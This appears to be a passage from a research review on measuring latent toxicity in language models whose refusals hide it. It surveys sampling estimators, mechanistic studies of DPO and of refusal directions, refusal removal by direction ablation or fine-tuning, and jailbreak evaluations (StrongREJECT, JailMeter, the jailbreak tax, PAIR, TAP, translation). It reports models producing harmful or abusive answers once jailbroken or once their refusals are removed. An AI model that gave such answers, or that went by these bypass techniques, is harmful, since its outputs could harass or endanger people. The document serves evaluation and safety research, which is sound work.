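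A small test will usually miss the riskiest queries, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest ones it contains. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. They found that, for large *n*, −log *Q*(*n*) often falls by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 reaches a probability of 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third. If the pattern continues, one query in 10,000 will reach about 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 will reach about 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%.

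They tested this mainly on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They did not test toxicity, which would be harder to forecast in one respect. In most of their experiments they calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, but an insult can take many forms. A toxicity forecast would need many sampled answers per prompt, as in their smaller experiment where they searched for keywords anywhere in the answer.

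The forecasts also assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in deployment. TET would break this assumption because its prompts were selected for having drawn toxic answers. A random sample of the original conversations would be a better starting point. Averaging the elicitation probabilities over that sample would estimate how often the users in those conversations would get toxic answers, though people who want abusive answers may change their prompts once a model starts refusing.

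Sampling many answers can reveal harmful behavior that a single answer misses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each request, always choosing the most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

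A judge's mistakes matter more in such large samples. If a judge flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, it would flag 63% of requests at least once even if the model never answered harmfully. For Olmo-3-7B, the actual rate of false alarms must have been lower, but some of the rare answers flagged as harmful may still be errors.

Taking 10,000 samples per prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration. With *k* sampled answers, the estimate is

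(1/*k*) × the sum of *h*ᵢ × *P*ᵢ/*A*ᵢ,

where *h*ᵢ is 1 if answer *i* is harmful and 0 otherwise, *P*ᵢ is its probability under the original model and *A*ᵢ is its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is 100 times as likely to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts for only a hundredth. The estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The researchers could check this only down to probabilities of about one in 10,000, and some of their estimates are far smaller.

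In the same study, a language model paraphrased each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability that Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from about one in a million to 19% with the riskiest paraphrase. EvoTox's gains may therefore come partly from trying many wordings, and the probability measured for one wording is a poor predictor of the probability for another.

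Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare toxic answers without altering the model. They pause a batch of answers at intervals, copy the unfinished ones that seem more likely to turn toxic and drop some of the others. They adjust each answer's weight so that the copying does not inflate the estimate.

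The method was tested on a small model that writes children's stories. In more than a million plain samples from one opening, about 1.24 stories in 100,000 were toxic. One version of the method gave an average estimate of 1.29 in 100,000 over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each. But the standard deviation between runs was 2.0 in 100,000, larger than the estimate, so a single run would be unreliable. The method was about twice as efficient as plain sampling.

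It had no clear advantage for less rare answers. On hate and harassment requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the true rate was about 3.8%, and estimates from 1,024 samples had a standard deviation of 0.76 percentage points. Plain sampling with the same number of answers would have had a standard error of about 0.6 points.

Both methods need access to the model's internals, so outside testers can't apply them to most commercial models. Plain sampling doesn't need this access, and it could also help show what refusals hide. If a model refuses a plain request for an insult 99.9% of the time, 10,000 attempts should yield about ten compliant answers with wording unaffected by any jailbreak. Their average score would be the model's conditional toxicity on the plain request. That score could still understate latent toxicity, because the model may comply when it treats the request as a joke.

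## Evidence from inside models: is toxic generation removed or blocked?

The case for scoring jailbroken answers assumes that training blocks toxic text without removing the model's ability to produce it. With open-weight models, researchers can partly check this assumption by examining the internal activity that leads to a toxic word or a refusal.

"Blocked" can mean two things. Training may add refusals and leave the rest of the model's writing unchanged, or it may make that writing milder, even though the model could still produce abuse. Removing the refusals would restore the original level of toxicity only in the first case.

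Overall toxicity barely separates the two when a model refuses most prompts, because the score then depends mainly on the refusals.

### Toxic directions in a small model

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the source of toxic words in GPT-2 medium, a base model with about 355 million parameters. For each token, the model keeps a vector of 1,024 numbers, which it updates in 24 successive layers. Each layer includes 4,096 neurons, which together add the following to the vector *x*:

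*m*₁*v*₁ + *m*₂*v*₂ + … + *m*₄₀₉₆*v*₄₀₉₆, where *m*ᵢ = *f*(*x* · *k*ᵢ).

The vector *k*ᵢ determines which inputs activate neuron *i*, and *f* is a fixed function that keeps inactive neurons close to zero. The activation *m*ᵢ is how strongly the neuron responds, and *v*ᵢ is the direction in which it shifts *x*.

Some of these directions make particular words more likely. If *w* is the model's vector for a word, adding *mv* directly multiplies that word's relative probability by e^(*m*(*w* · *v*)). If *w* · *v* is 1 for a swear word, an activation of *m* = 2 multiplies its relative probability by about 7.4, while *m* = 0.5 multiplies it by only about 1.6. A lower activation can therefore make a model swear less even if *v* stays the same.

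To find the toxic directions, Lee and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, on GPT-2's internal vectors for online comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. The researchers then treated its weights as a direction and picked the 128 neurons whose *v* was most closely aligned with it. The most closely aligned neurons promoted swear words and insults.

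They then checked that these directions affect what GPT-2 writes. On 1,199 of the "challenging" prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, its average toxicity was 0.453. Subtracting one neuron's direction during generation lowered the average to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245.

Next, the researchers used DPO to train GPT-2 on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, one toxic and one not. Neither continuation was a refusal, so the training never rewarded refusing. Average toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.208. For the fragment "You are such a piece of", the original model's most likely next word was a swear word. After training, the most likely word was "work", and the model went on to compliment someone's work. The swear word was still the third most likely.

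The toxic directions had hardly changed. Every set of weights in the trained model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original counterpart, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. But the toxic neurons were less active, because many tiny changes in earlier layers had together shifted *x* away from the inputs that activate them. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the ability to write toxic text rather than removing it.

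Nearly identical weights are weak evidence on their own that toxic generation was blocked rather than removed, since the small changes were enough to halve the toxicity. The researchers provided better evidence by reversing the effect. When they made seven toxic neurons respond more strongly, average toxicity rose to 0.458, almost exactly its original level, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. The close match may be partly luck, because the same change might have made the original model more toxic too. Still, the toxic directions clearly remained in the model and could be reactivated.

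The result only partly supports the masking argument. The trained model could still write abuse, as the argument requires, but it had no refusals to remove. It completed the same prompts with milder text, so a tester who scored only its compliant answers would find them less than half as toxic as the original model's.

### A change spread across the network

One small base model, trained for one narrow purpose, is enough to show that preference training can work this way, but not that it does in chat models, which are much larger and learn to refuse as well as to write differently.

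Later work narrowed the explanation even for GPT-2. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Lee, repeated the training on four models of up to 8 billion parameters. To measure how much the toxic neurons mattered, they set selected neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO and left the others unchanged. If DPO reduced toxicity mainly by lowering the activations of toxic neurons, changing only those neurons should have produced most of the reduction.

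| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 most toxic neurons changed | Four groups of neurons changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 most toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, and only about 3% in Llama and Gemma. (The scores come from a different classifier, Detoxify, so GPT-2's 0.545 does not contradict the earlier 0.453.)

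The rest of the effect came from small shifts in a very large number of neurons. Some neurons that push towards toxic words became less active, and others that push away from them became more active. Just over half of all neurons shifted in a way that reduced toxicity, while the rest partly offset the reduction. Yang and colleagues sorted the toxicity-reducing neurons into four groups, according to which way they push and whether their activation was positive or negative before training. Changing all four groups reproduced 85% of DPO's effect in Llama and 94% in Gemma, and exceeded it in GPT-2 and Mistral. Some overshoot is to be expected because the four groups leave out the neurons that offset the reduction.

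Yang and colleagues also lowered toxicity by editing activations during generation, without changing any weights. One setting reduced Llama-3.1-8B's toxicity score to 0.241, the same as DPO. Since a model can generate much less toxic text with its weights unchanged, finding that the components that produce toxic text survived training is not enough to estimate how toxic the model would be without refusals.

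### Recognising harm and refusing

Both experiments used base models that continue text. In chat models, the masking argument also depends on refusal being separable from the rest of the model's processing. If refusing and recognising a harmful request were the same internal process, removing refusal would also change how the model treats the request, and perhaps what it writes in reply.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared internal activity in three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at the end of the user's request and at the end of the formatting markers that follow it. Activity at the first point mostly reflected whether the request was harmful, while activity at the second mostly reflected whether the model was about to refuse. The researchers also calculated one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, and in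 Llama 2 the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

Pushing the models' activity towards either harmfulness or refusal could make them refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, pushing towards harmfulness tended to change the normal answer of "No" to "Certainly", while pushing towards refusal left it at "No". For harmful requests, pushing away from harmfulness produced "No", but pushing away from refusal did not.

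The test is good evidence that the directions differ. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the assessment of harm unchanged, because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal. If the refusal direction makes such words more likely, that effect could hide a change in the assessment.

Zhao and colleagues then examined successful jailbreak prompts. Some weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high. Persuasive rewordings sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal too. A jailbroken answer may therefore come from a model that still represents the request as harmful or from one that no longer does, and the text may differ between the two cases.

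How often the signals disagree depends on the model. Among harmful requests that the models accepted without a jailbreak, the harmfulness signal correctly identified 94% in Llama 2, but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2. In the two newer models, many failures to refuse look more like failures to detect harm, although the signal may also be an imperfect measure.

None of this evidence shows how toxic the answers are. A model can internally represent a request for an insult as harmful and still write a mild insult when it complies.

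### One refusal direction or several?

Researchers disagree about how simple the refusal mechanism is. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found one direction in each that strongly controlled refusal. Removing it made the models answer many harmful requests that they normally refused, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones, including a request to list the health benefits of yoga. They are cautious about what the direction represents, and note that it could stand for "harm" or "danger".

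In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) argue that this account is incomplete. They calculated separate directions in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, requests for professional advice, tasks beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly unrelated.

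Yet strengthening any of the 11 directions had much the same effect, making the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The directions differed mainly in how they made the models refuse. For instance, one produced moral objections, and another produced statements that the model is not human. Some of this similarity is a ceiling effect, because the models refused nearly everything at the strengths the paper highlights.

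Weakening the directions revealed clearer differences between them. On a pooled set of harmful prompts that the models normally refused, removing the hate-speech direction alone ended 6.5% of refusals in Qwen, 19.1% in Llama and 0.4% in Gemma. A component drawn from all 11 kinds of refusal accounted for 70% to 87% of them. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a common core, with additional features for particular subjects and styles.

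The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction can control most refusals of harmful requests, while Joad and colleagues showed that refusals still differ internally. A method that removes refusals in general may therefore work less well on refusals of abusive requests, so a toxicity tester would have to measure the compliance rate on the toxicity prompts themselves.

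### Comparing models with and without refusals

Researchers can test the masking argument without a jailbreak by removing a model's refusals. The prompt can then be a plain request, with no instruction to swear or play an abusive character. If the model answers nearly every prompt, its average score also avoids most of the missing-data problem that affects conditional toxicity.

This works only if removing refusals changes little else. Arditi and colleagues compared the modified models with the originals on standard tests, and most results were about the same. The modified Llama 3 70B scored 79.8 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the original scored 79.9. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the modified model scored 90.8, compared with 91.2 for the original.

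The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Accuracy fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points for the largest model in each of five families. The researchers note that many of its questions concern stereotypes, conspiracies and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models refuse. The modification therefore seems to affect answers most on the subjects a toxicity test would cover. Some modified models also still did not fulfill many harmful requests, and how many depended heavily on the system prompt.

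Arditi and colleagues used a classifier for unsafe content, which does not measure how rude an answer is. Testing the masking argument would require toxicity scores for three versions of the same model: the base model, the chat model and the chat model without refusals. Suppose the base model averages 0.50 on a set of prompts. If the chat model without refusals averages 0.48, its refusals were hiding almost all of the original toxicity. If it averages 0.20, training has made the writing itself much less toxic.

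Such a comparison would also be difficult. Sentence fragments suit the base model and direct requests suit the chat model, so the prompts would favour one or the other. The chat model also follows instructions better, so it can be more toxic than its base model when asked for abuse, as InstructGPT was. And outsiders can't modify a commercial model available only through a public service.

The same comparison could show how much toxicity a jailbreak itself adds. If the modified model's responses to plain requests averaged 0.20 for toxicity and the original model's responses to jailbroken requests averaged 0.60, most of the jailbreak score would come from something other than the lack of refusals. The jailbreak might have added the toxicity, or the two averages might cover different prompts.

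### A parallel from cultural knowledge

There is better evidence of masking for factual knowledge. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, asked 26 models how people in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa would answer survey questions. They compared the models' answers with those of real respondents and scored accuracy as

1 − |model's answer − average human answer| / length of the answer scale.

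On 29 sensitive questions, about subjects such as domestic violence and the acceptance of homosexuality, accuracy averaged 0.476 for base models and 0.658 after the full course of training, counting only the answers that models gave. A score of 0.658 still means an error of about a third of the scale.

These averages cover different sets of models, and only three of the 26 models are base models. The OLMo-3 family allows a fairer comparison because its developers released a version from each stage of training. The table shows the results for the 32-billion-parameter model on the sensitive questions.

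| Training stage | Refusal rate | Accuracy of answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| Final reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

From supervised fine-tuning onwards, refusals nearly quadrupled but accuracy did not fall. Zahraei and colleagues call this an "alignment veto", meaning that the model has the answer but training stops it from giving it. The base model complicates this interpretation because it failed to answer a fifth of the questions, more than either of the next two versions. It may have failed differently, such as by rambling instead of declining.

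Accuracy could also stay high because the model had started refusing the questions it would have got wrong, just as refusals can distort conditional toxicity. The researchers checked this for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model by measuring accuracy only on the questions that all four versions had answered. Accuracy still rose, from 0.513 for the base model to 0.581 after DPO.

They also looked for the withheld answers. When a model refused, they calculated the average answer implied by the probabilities it gave to the permitted answers at the first token of its response. On sensitive questions, these implied answers scored 0.718 for accuracy, compared with 0.690 for the answers that models gave freely. The difference is small, and the two figures cover different mixes of questions, so the refused questions may have been easier. Models often refused questions about homosexuality but were fairly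 accurate when they answered them, whereas they readily answered questions about gender equality and often got them wrong. On a wider set of 222 sensitive questions, the difference in average accuracy disappeared.

The stronger finding, that models stay accurate as refusals rise, doesn't fully apply to toxic language. Researchers can tell whether a model still has the information to answer a survey question because the question has a correct answer, whereas a request for an insult has only possible replies, from mild to vicious. A model can retain its knowledge of a slur, as it does a survey result, while becoming much less likely to use the word.

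Training also affects knowledge and abusive wording differently. Developers reward accurate answers, so they have no reason to make a model's knowledge worse. They often penalise abusive wording directly, which may change how the model writes even when it complies. A survey answer is also easier to measure during a refusal, because it can be a single token whose probability researchers can read. The toxicity of a reply depends on many successive tokens, most of which the model never generates if it opens with an apology.

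The cultural results can't be explained by blocking alone either. During supervised fine-tuning, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model became much more accurate while its refusal rate fell, so training changed its answers as well as how often it refused.

### When training changes the writing

Lee and Yang and their colleagues reduced toxicity without teaching models to refuse, which is the clearest evidence against simple masking. In Llama-3.1-8B, DPO cut average toxicity by about half on prompts chosen because they tend to elicit toxic text. Since this reduction did not come from refusals, a jailbreak that only prevented refusals would not have reversed it.

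How much training changes a model's writing seems to depend on the training examples. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, training that included DPO had almost no net effect on toxicity, and the preferred responses were only slightly less toxic than the rejected ones. Lee and colleagues instead built their pairs to contrast toxic with non-toxic text. If a developer mainly rewards refusals over abusive responses, the model may learn to refuse but otherwise write much as before. Also rewarding mild answers over harsh ones should make its compliant answers milder.

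Commercial models probably get some of both kinds of training, in proportions that outsiders don't know. The share of toxicity that refusals hide may therefore differ between models, and jailbreak scores may not measure the same thing in each.

Developers can also filter abusive text out of the data before they train the base model. If a slur rarely appears in that data, the model will give it a low probability whether or not the model refuses, so removing its refusals should expose less toxicity.

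Filtering the training data is unlikely to completely remove a model's ability to produce toxic text. Novels, news reports and court records contain insults, and a jailbreak can supply offensive words that the model then repeats. Filtering could also make toxic text harder to detect or steer away from. The probe in GPT-2 worked because the model represented toxic and non-toxic text differently, and a model that had seen little abuse might represent the difference less clearly.

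A direct test would train two base models on the same dataset, with abusive text filtered out for one of them, and then give both the same preference training. The tester would compare the toxicity of their responses to prompts that contained no abuse and that neither model refused. If the model trained on filtered data gave less toxic answers, the difference would come from what it had learned to write, because both models would have had the same training in when to refuse.

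## StrongREJECT: how a jailbreak changes the output being measured

A jailbreak changes the prompt, so the answer may differ from what the model would have written if it had not refused the original request. Disguising the request, specifying the answer's format or assigning the model a character could all alter the text as well as prevent a refusal.

Most of the evidence on how jailbreaks change a model's output comes from research into how useful the answers are to someone with bad intentions. In *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's refusals 43% of the time. The earlier paper had printed only the opening of an answer about explosives. When Souly and colleagues generated full answers, the answers were vague or incoherent and contained nothing a reader could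 act on.

### Forbidden questions and a score for usefulness

The StrongREJECT benchmark has 313 forbidden questions, with at least 50 in each of six categories: illegal goods and services, non-violent crime, hate and harassment, disinformation, violence, and sexual content. The researchers discarded questions that leading models answered without a jailbreak, a check that TrustLLM's jailbreak test lacked. They kept only questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that raters could tell a good answer from a bad one.

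A language model acts as the judge. It decides whether the response is a refusal (1) or not (0), and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

An answer rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5. A refusal scores zero, and the judge must also treat a response with no relevant content as a refusal.

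To validate the score, Souly and colleagues collected 1,361 responses from four models under 17 jailbreaks. Five people rated how much each response would help a malicious user, and the median rating was used as the reference. The table compares some of the automated judges with these ratings, with all scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Judge | Average score minus human rating | Average size of error |
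|---|---|---|
| Search for typical words of refusal | +0.484 | 0.580 |
| GPT-4 Judge, which rates harmfulness | +0.208 | 0.262 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.161 | 0.197 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.012 | 0.077 |

Souly and colleagues conclude that earlier judges tended to credit responses just for containing toxic language or not explicitly refusing. In their example, a model swears and agrees to help with a request for harassment, but then only repeats the request in pieces. GPT-4 Judge and the moderation service both gave this response the maximum score, while StrongREJECT gave it zero.

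StrongREJECT provides strong evidence about missing refusals, because the word search overrated responses by nearly half the scale. Its evidence about toxic language rests mainly on the one illustration. The moderation service rated responses too low on average, and its error on responses that people found at least partly useful was 0.761, so it must have missed most of them.

### Harmful answers and toxic answers

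A moderation service can miss answers that help someone do harm, because they may contain no offensive words. Suppose a user asks for a message that will trick a neighbour into handing over his savings. The responses and scores below are invented.

| Response | Toxicity score | StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|
| A warm, convincing letter about a fictitious investment | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| A string of insults aimed at the user, and no letter | 0.92 | 0 |
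| A polite refusal | 0.05 | 0 |

A toxicity test would rank the insults as the worst response because they are abusive, even though they are useless. StrongREJECT would give that rank to the letter, which is polite but dangerous.

The two scores can disagree even on hateful requests. One StrongREJECT prompt is a request for a bakery advertisement that discourages LGBTQ+ customers, and a cheerful, courteous advertisement would serve that purpose. The scores should agree more often on requests for insults, since an insult has to be rude to work. But a long string of swearing that never mentions the intended target would still score high for toxicity and low for usefulness.

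### How many unrefused answers do what was asked?

TrustLLM counts every response that is not a refusal as a success, which may include many that do not answer the question. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied 11 kinds of jailbreak to 60 malicious questions, collected GPT-4o mini's responses and removed those containing stock refusal phrases. People then labelled 330 of the remaining responses, counting a response as a success only if it showed an understanding of the question and answered it completely.

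In the published results, a judge that never detected a success was right 77.9% of the time, which implies that about 73 of the 330, or 22%, were successes. TrustLLM used other requests and models, so this share does not apply to it. Still, an average over every unrefused response could be based largely on text that does not do what the user asked.

JailMeter's judge, also called JailMeter, splits a response into pieces and selects those that bear on the original question. It then revises the selection for relevance and brevity, and judges only what remains. Huang's team call the discarded text "jailbreak noise". This noise may be the most important part of the response for a toxicity test. A judge like JailMeter would probably discard the swearing that opens TrustLLM's printed example, while Perspective API scores it with the rest. Scoring a response with and without the noise would show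 how much of its toxicity lies outside the answer to the question.

JailMeter agreed with the human labels on 97.3% of responses. StrongREJECT agreed on 80.9% and detected only 25.7% of the successes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to StrongREJECT, because its graded score needs a cut-off to give a yes-or-no result, and a lower cut-off would detect more successes. JailMeter's developers also tested it on their own dataset, labelled according to their own definition of success, and recommend GPT-4o mini as the underlying model because it agreed best with those labels. With GPT-4o, JailMeter's accuracy fell to 91.2%.

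StrongREJECT depended even more on the underlying model. With the newer and more capable GPT-5.1, it detected none of the successes, apparently because that model applied the criteria too strictly. A published score from this kind of judge therefore means little unless readers know which model did the judging.

### Testing whether jailbreaks reduce ability

Souly and colleagues found that most of the 37 jailbreaks they tried scored much lower than their inventors had claimed. A low score could mean models still refused, or that they complied but answered badly. To tell these apart, the researchers needed cases in which a model would answer with or without a jailbreak.

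StrongREJECT first tested jailbreaks on Dolphin, a version of the open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B without its safety training. Dolphin answers forbidden questions without a jailbreak, so differences in its scores should reflect answer quality. StrongREJECT then applied the same jailbreaks to 171 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU and gave them to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best overcame other models' refusals tended to produce worse answers.

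The MMLU test is more convincing because its questions have correct answers, while the Dolphin test relies on the StrongREJECT judge, which might give an answer a lower score for its odd format. But Souly and colleagues assume that GPT-4o is always willing to answer a harmless question. A model may refuse a harmless question because the jailbreak around it looks suspicious, and the test would then count the refusal as lost ability.

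Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss more precisely. They point out that even experts struggle to grade answers to truly harmful questions, and that outsiders rarely have an unrestricted version of the model for comparison. So they chose questions in mathematics and biology with known answers, and made models refuse them, either by instruction or by further training. They could then jailbreak each model and check its answers against the original model's. They define the jailbreak tax as

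(original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy,

where the accuracy when jailbroken covers only responses that are not refusals. If accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, the tax is 50%. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 70B under the ban by instruction.

| Type of jailbreak | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Further instruction that lifts the ban | No measurable loss |
| Retraining on ordinary questions and answers | Little |
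| Many examples of answered questions in the prompt | Little |
| Translation into another language | More than 40% on the hardest mathematics |
| Rewriting by another model, with a branching search (TAP) | More than 40% on the hardest mathematics |
| Repeated rewriting by another model (PAIR) | More than 80% on the hardest mathematics, and up to 91% on school mathematics |

Lifting the ban restored full accuracy, so the ban had not damaged the model's ability and the losses came from the jailbreaks. Jailbreaks that worked about equally often could reduce accuracy by very different amounts, so a high attack success rate does not guarantee accurate answers. Some of PAIR's loss may come from its rewriting model changing the questions. If it alters a number, the target model may correctly solve a different problem. Nikolić and colleagues therefore also ran a version of PAIR that told the rewriting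 model not to change the question.

They also tested refusals that a developer had trained into a model. They reworded school mathematics problems to be about bombs or drugs, and Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly refused to answer them. To control for the strange wording, they reworded the same problems to be about things like unicorns and magic potions. Jailbreaks reduced Claude's accuracy on the bomb and drug problems by up to 26% compared with the unicorn versions.

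The jailbreak tax has the same weakness as conditional toxicity, because it compares the original accuracy on all the questions with the jailbroken accuracy on only those the model answered. The many-shot jailbreak got answers to fewer than 20% of the biology questions. If those were the easier ones, the true loss of accuracy was larger than reported. Comparing the two accuracies on the same questions would avoid this problem.

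### Smaller losses in newer models

Nikolić and colleagues found that larger Llama models did not lose less accuracy when jailbroken, across sizes from 8 to 405 billion parameters. More recent models seem to lose less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a study from Anthropic, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put science questions inside 28 jailbreaks and gave them to five of the company's Claude models. Average accuracy fell by 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the five, but by 7.7% for Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning.

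The two studies used different jailbreaks, which may explain much of the disagreement. In 19 of Zhu and colleagues' 28 jailbreaks, the question is encoded. Opus 4.5 could decode some ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, so Haiku 4.5 could not answer those questions even if it knew the answers. The researchers also tried ten ways of asking for each jailbreak and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

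Performance fell more on questions that needed more reasoning. The average loss across models was 21.8% on the most demanding test and 12.0% on the one that mostly required recall. Insults take little reasoning to write, so a jailbreak might weaken them less than it weakens solutions to mathematics problems. But neither study measured tone, and multiple-choice accuracy can't stand in for it, because a model could swear and still answer every question correctly.

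### Compliance without a jailbreak prompt

A natural baseline for a jailbroken answer is the same model's answer with its refusals removed. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) show that this baseline depends on the method of removal. They altered two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, in three ways: training on examples of harmful answers, training with rewards for harmful answers, and suppressing an internal direction linked to refusal. All three methods produced nearly the maximum harmfulness score on harmful questions asked directly.

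The altered models differed greatly in other respects. Llama's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 76.9% to 2.4% after training on examples, but stayed at about 77% with the other two methods. When asked, the models trained with rewards still classified harmful requests as policy violations, even though they complied with them. Those trained on examples mostly lost this ability. In a separate test, 67% of Llama's compliant answers to harmful requests were valid after training on examples, compared with 82% after training with rewards.

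Kabir and Tiganj also told the models to reflect on safety before answering, and report that this worked far better on models trained with rewards than on those trained on examples. Their results show this difference only in Qwen, where the instruction lowered the harmfulness score from 5.0 to 1.0 in the model trained with rewards and from 4.8 to 4.1 in the one trained on examples. In Llama, the two scores fell by almost the same amount, from 5.0 to 2.7 with rewards and from 4.9 to 2.5 with examples.

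Kabir and Tiganj also report no repeat training runs and did not match the amount of training between methods, so some of the damage from training on examples may come from how intensive that training was. Still, the three modified versions differ so much in ability and in their judgement of requests that they may also differ in how rudely they write. A tester would therefore have to say which version serves as the baseline, rather than refer to *the* model without refusals.

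### Two errors in opposite directions

A jailbreak can distort a toxicity score in either direction. If it confuses the model or forces it into an awkward format, the answer may be too garbled or off-topic to be offensive, and the score will then understate latent toxicity. The accuracy losses make this plausible but are not direct evidence of it.

A jailbreak can also raise the toxicity score by making the model write in an abusive voice. DecodingTrust's adversarial system prompt explicitly asked for rudeness, and some jailbreaks in StrongREJECT's collection cast the model as a villain or ask it to rant. This may become a larger problem as models improve, because a model that can follow complicated instructions without losing accuracy can probably also stay in character.

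The two errors can cancel out and leave a plausible average. Suppose a model's latent toxicity on a set of prompts is 0.50. A jailbreak turns half the answers into irrelevant text scoring 0.05 and adds enough swearing to the other half to raise their scores to 0.95. The average is still 0.50, even though none of the answers resembles what the model would have written.

### Putting the jailbreak around benign questions

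A tester could adapt the MMLU test to detect the abusive voice by asking ordinary questions, such as how to boil an egg, with and without the jailbreak. The model should be willing to answer both times, so a difference in toxicity cannot come from overcoming a refusal. The averages below are hypothetical and cover only compliant answers.

| Prompt | Benign questions | Requests for toxic text |
|---|---|---|
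| No jailbreak | 0.02 | None (all refused) |
| Jailbreak X, which only disguises the request | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| Jailbreak Y, which assigns a crude character | 0.32 | 0.62 |

Jailbreak Y clearly adds a toxic tone of its own, since it raises the toxicity of answers about eggs by 0.30, while X raises it by almost nothing. Answers under Y score 0.29 higher than answers under X on the benign questions and 0.27 higher on the requests for toxic text. The added tone could therefore account for the whole gap between the two jailbreaks, and the model would have looked much more toxic to a tester who used only Y than to one who used only X.

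The control shows that Y adds toxicity, but how much to remove from its score of 0.62 on the toxic requests depends on an assumption that can't be tested with the benign questions. If the voice adds the same amount to every answer, subtracting the added 0.30 leaves 0.32 as the model's own toxicity. That assumption can't hold in general, because an answer that already scores 0.90 can gain only 0.10. Another possible assumption is that the voice multiplies the odds of toxicity, *p*/(1 − *p*), by a constant. On the benign questions the odds rise from 0.02/0.98 to 0.32/0.68, a factor of about 23. Dividing Y's odds on the toxic requests, 0.62/0.38, by 23 gives a corrected score of only about 0.07.

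A small difference on benign questions doesn't show that a jailbreak leaves toxic outputs unchanged either. An instruction to match the user's tone would leave an answer about eggs unchanged but make a requested insult much nastier. Matching the benign questions more closely to the harmful ones, following the idea behind the unicorn sums, would reduce this problem. For instance, the tester could pair a request for an abusive letter to a landlord with one for a firm but civil letter about the same broken boiler.

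The toxicity difference also doesn't show whether the jailbreak made the answers worse. To check this, some of the benign questions should have known correct answers, so that the tester can measure accuracy and toxicity on the same responses. If jailbreak X reduced accuracy from 90% to 50%, the low toxicity of its responses to the other requests might be partly due to the model becoming less capable. The tester should also count refusals of the benign questions, and compare only the questions that the model answered both with and without the jailbreak.

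The control is easiest to apply to jailbreaks with fixed wording. Methods such as PAIR write a new prompt for each request and revise it until the model complies, but a model may answer a benign question without any revision. The tester would therefore have to take a finished prompt and replace only the request inside it, which may be impossible if the rewriting has merged the request with the rest of the prompt.

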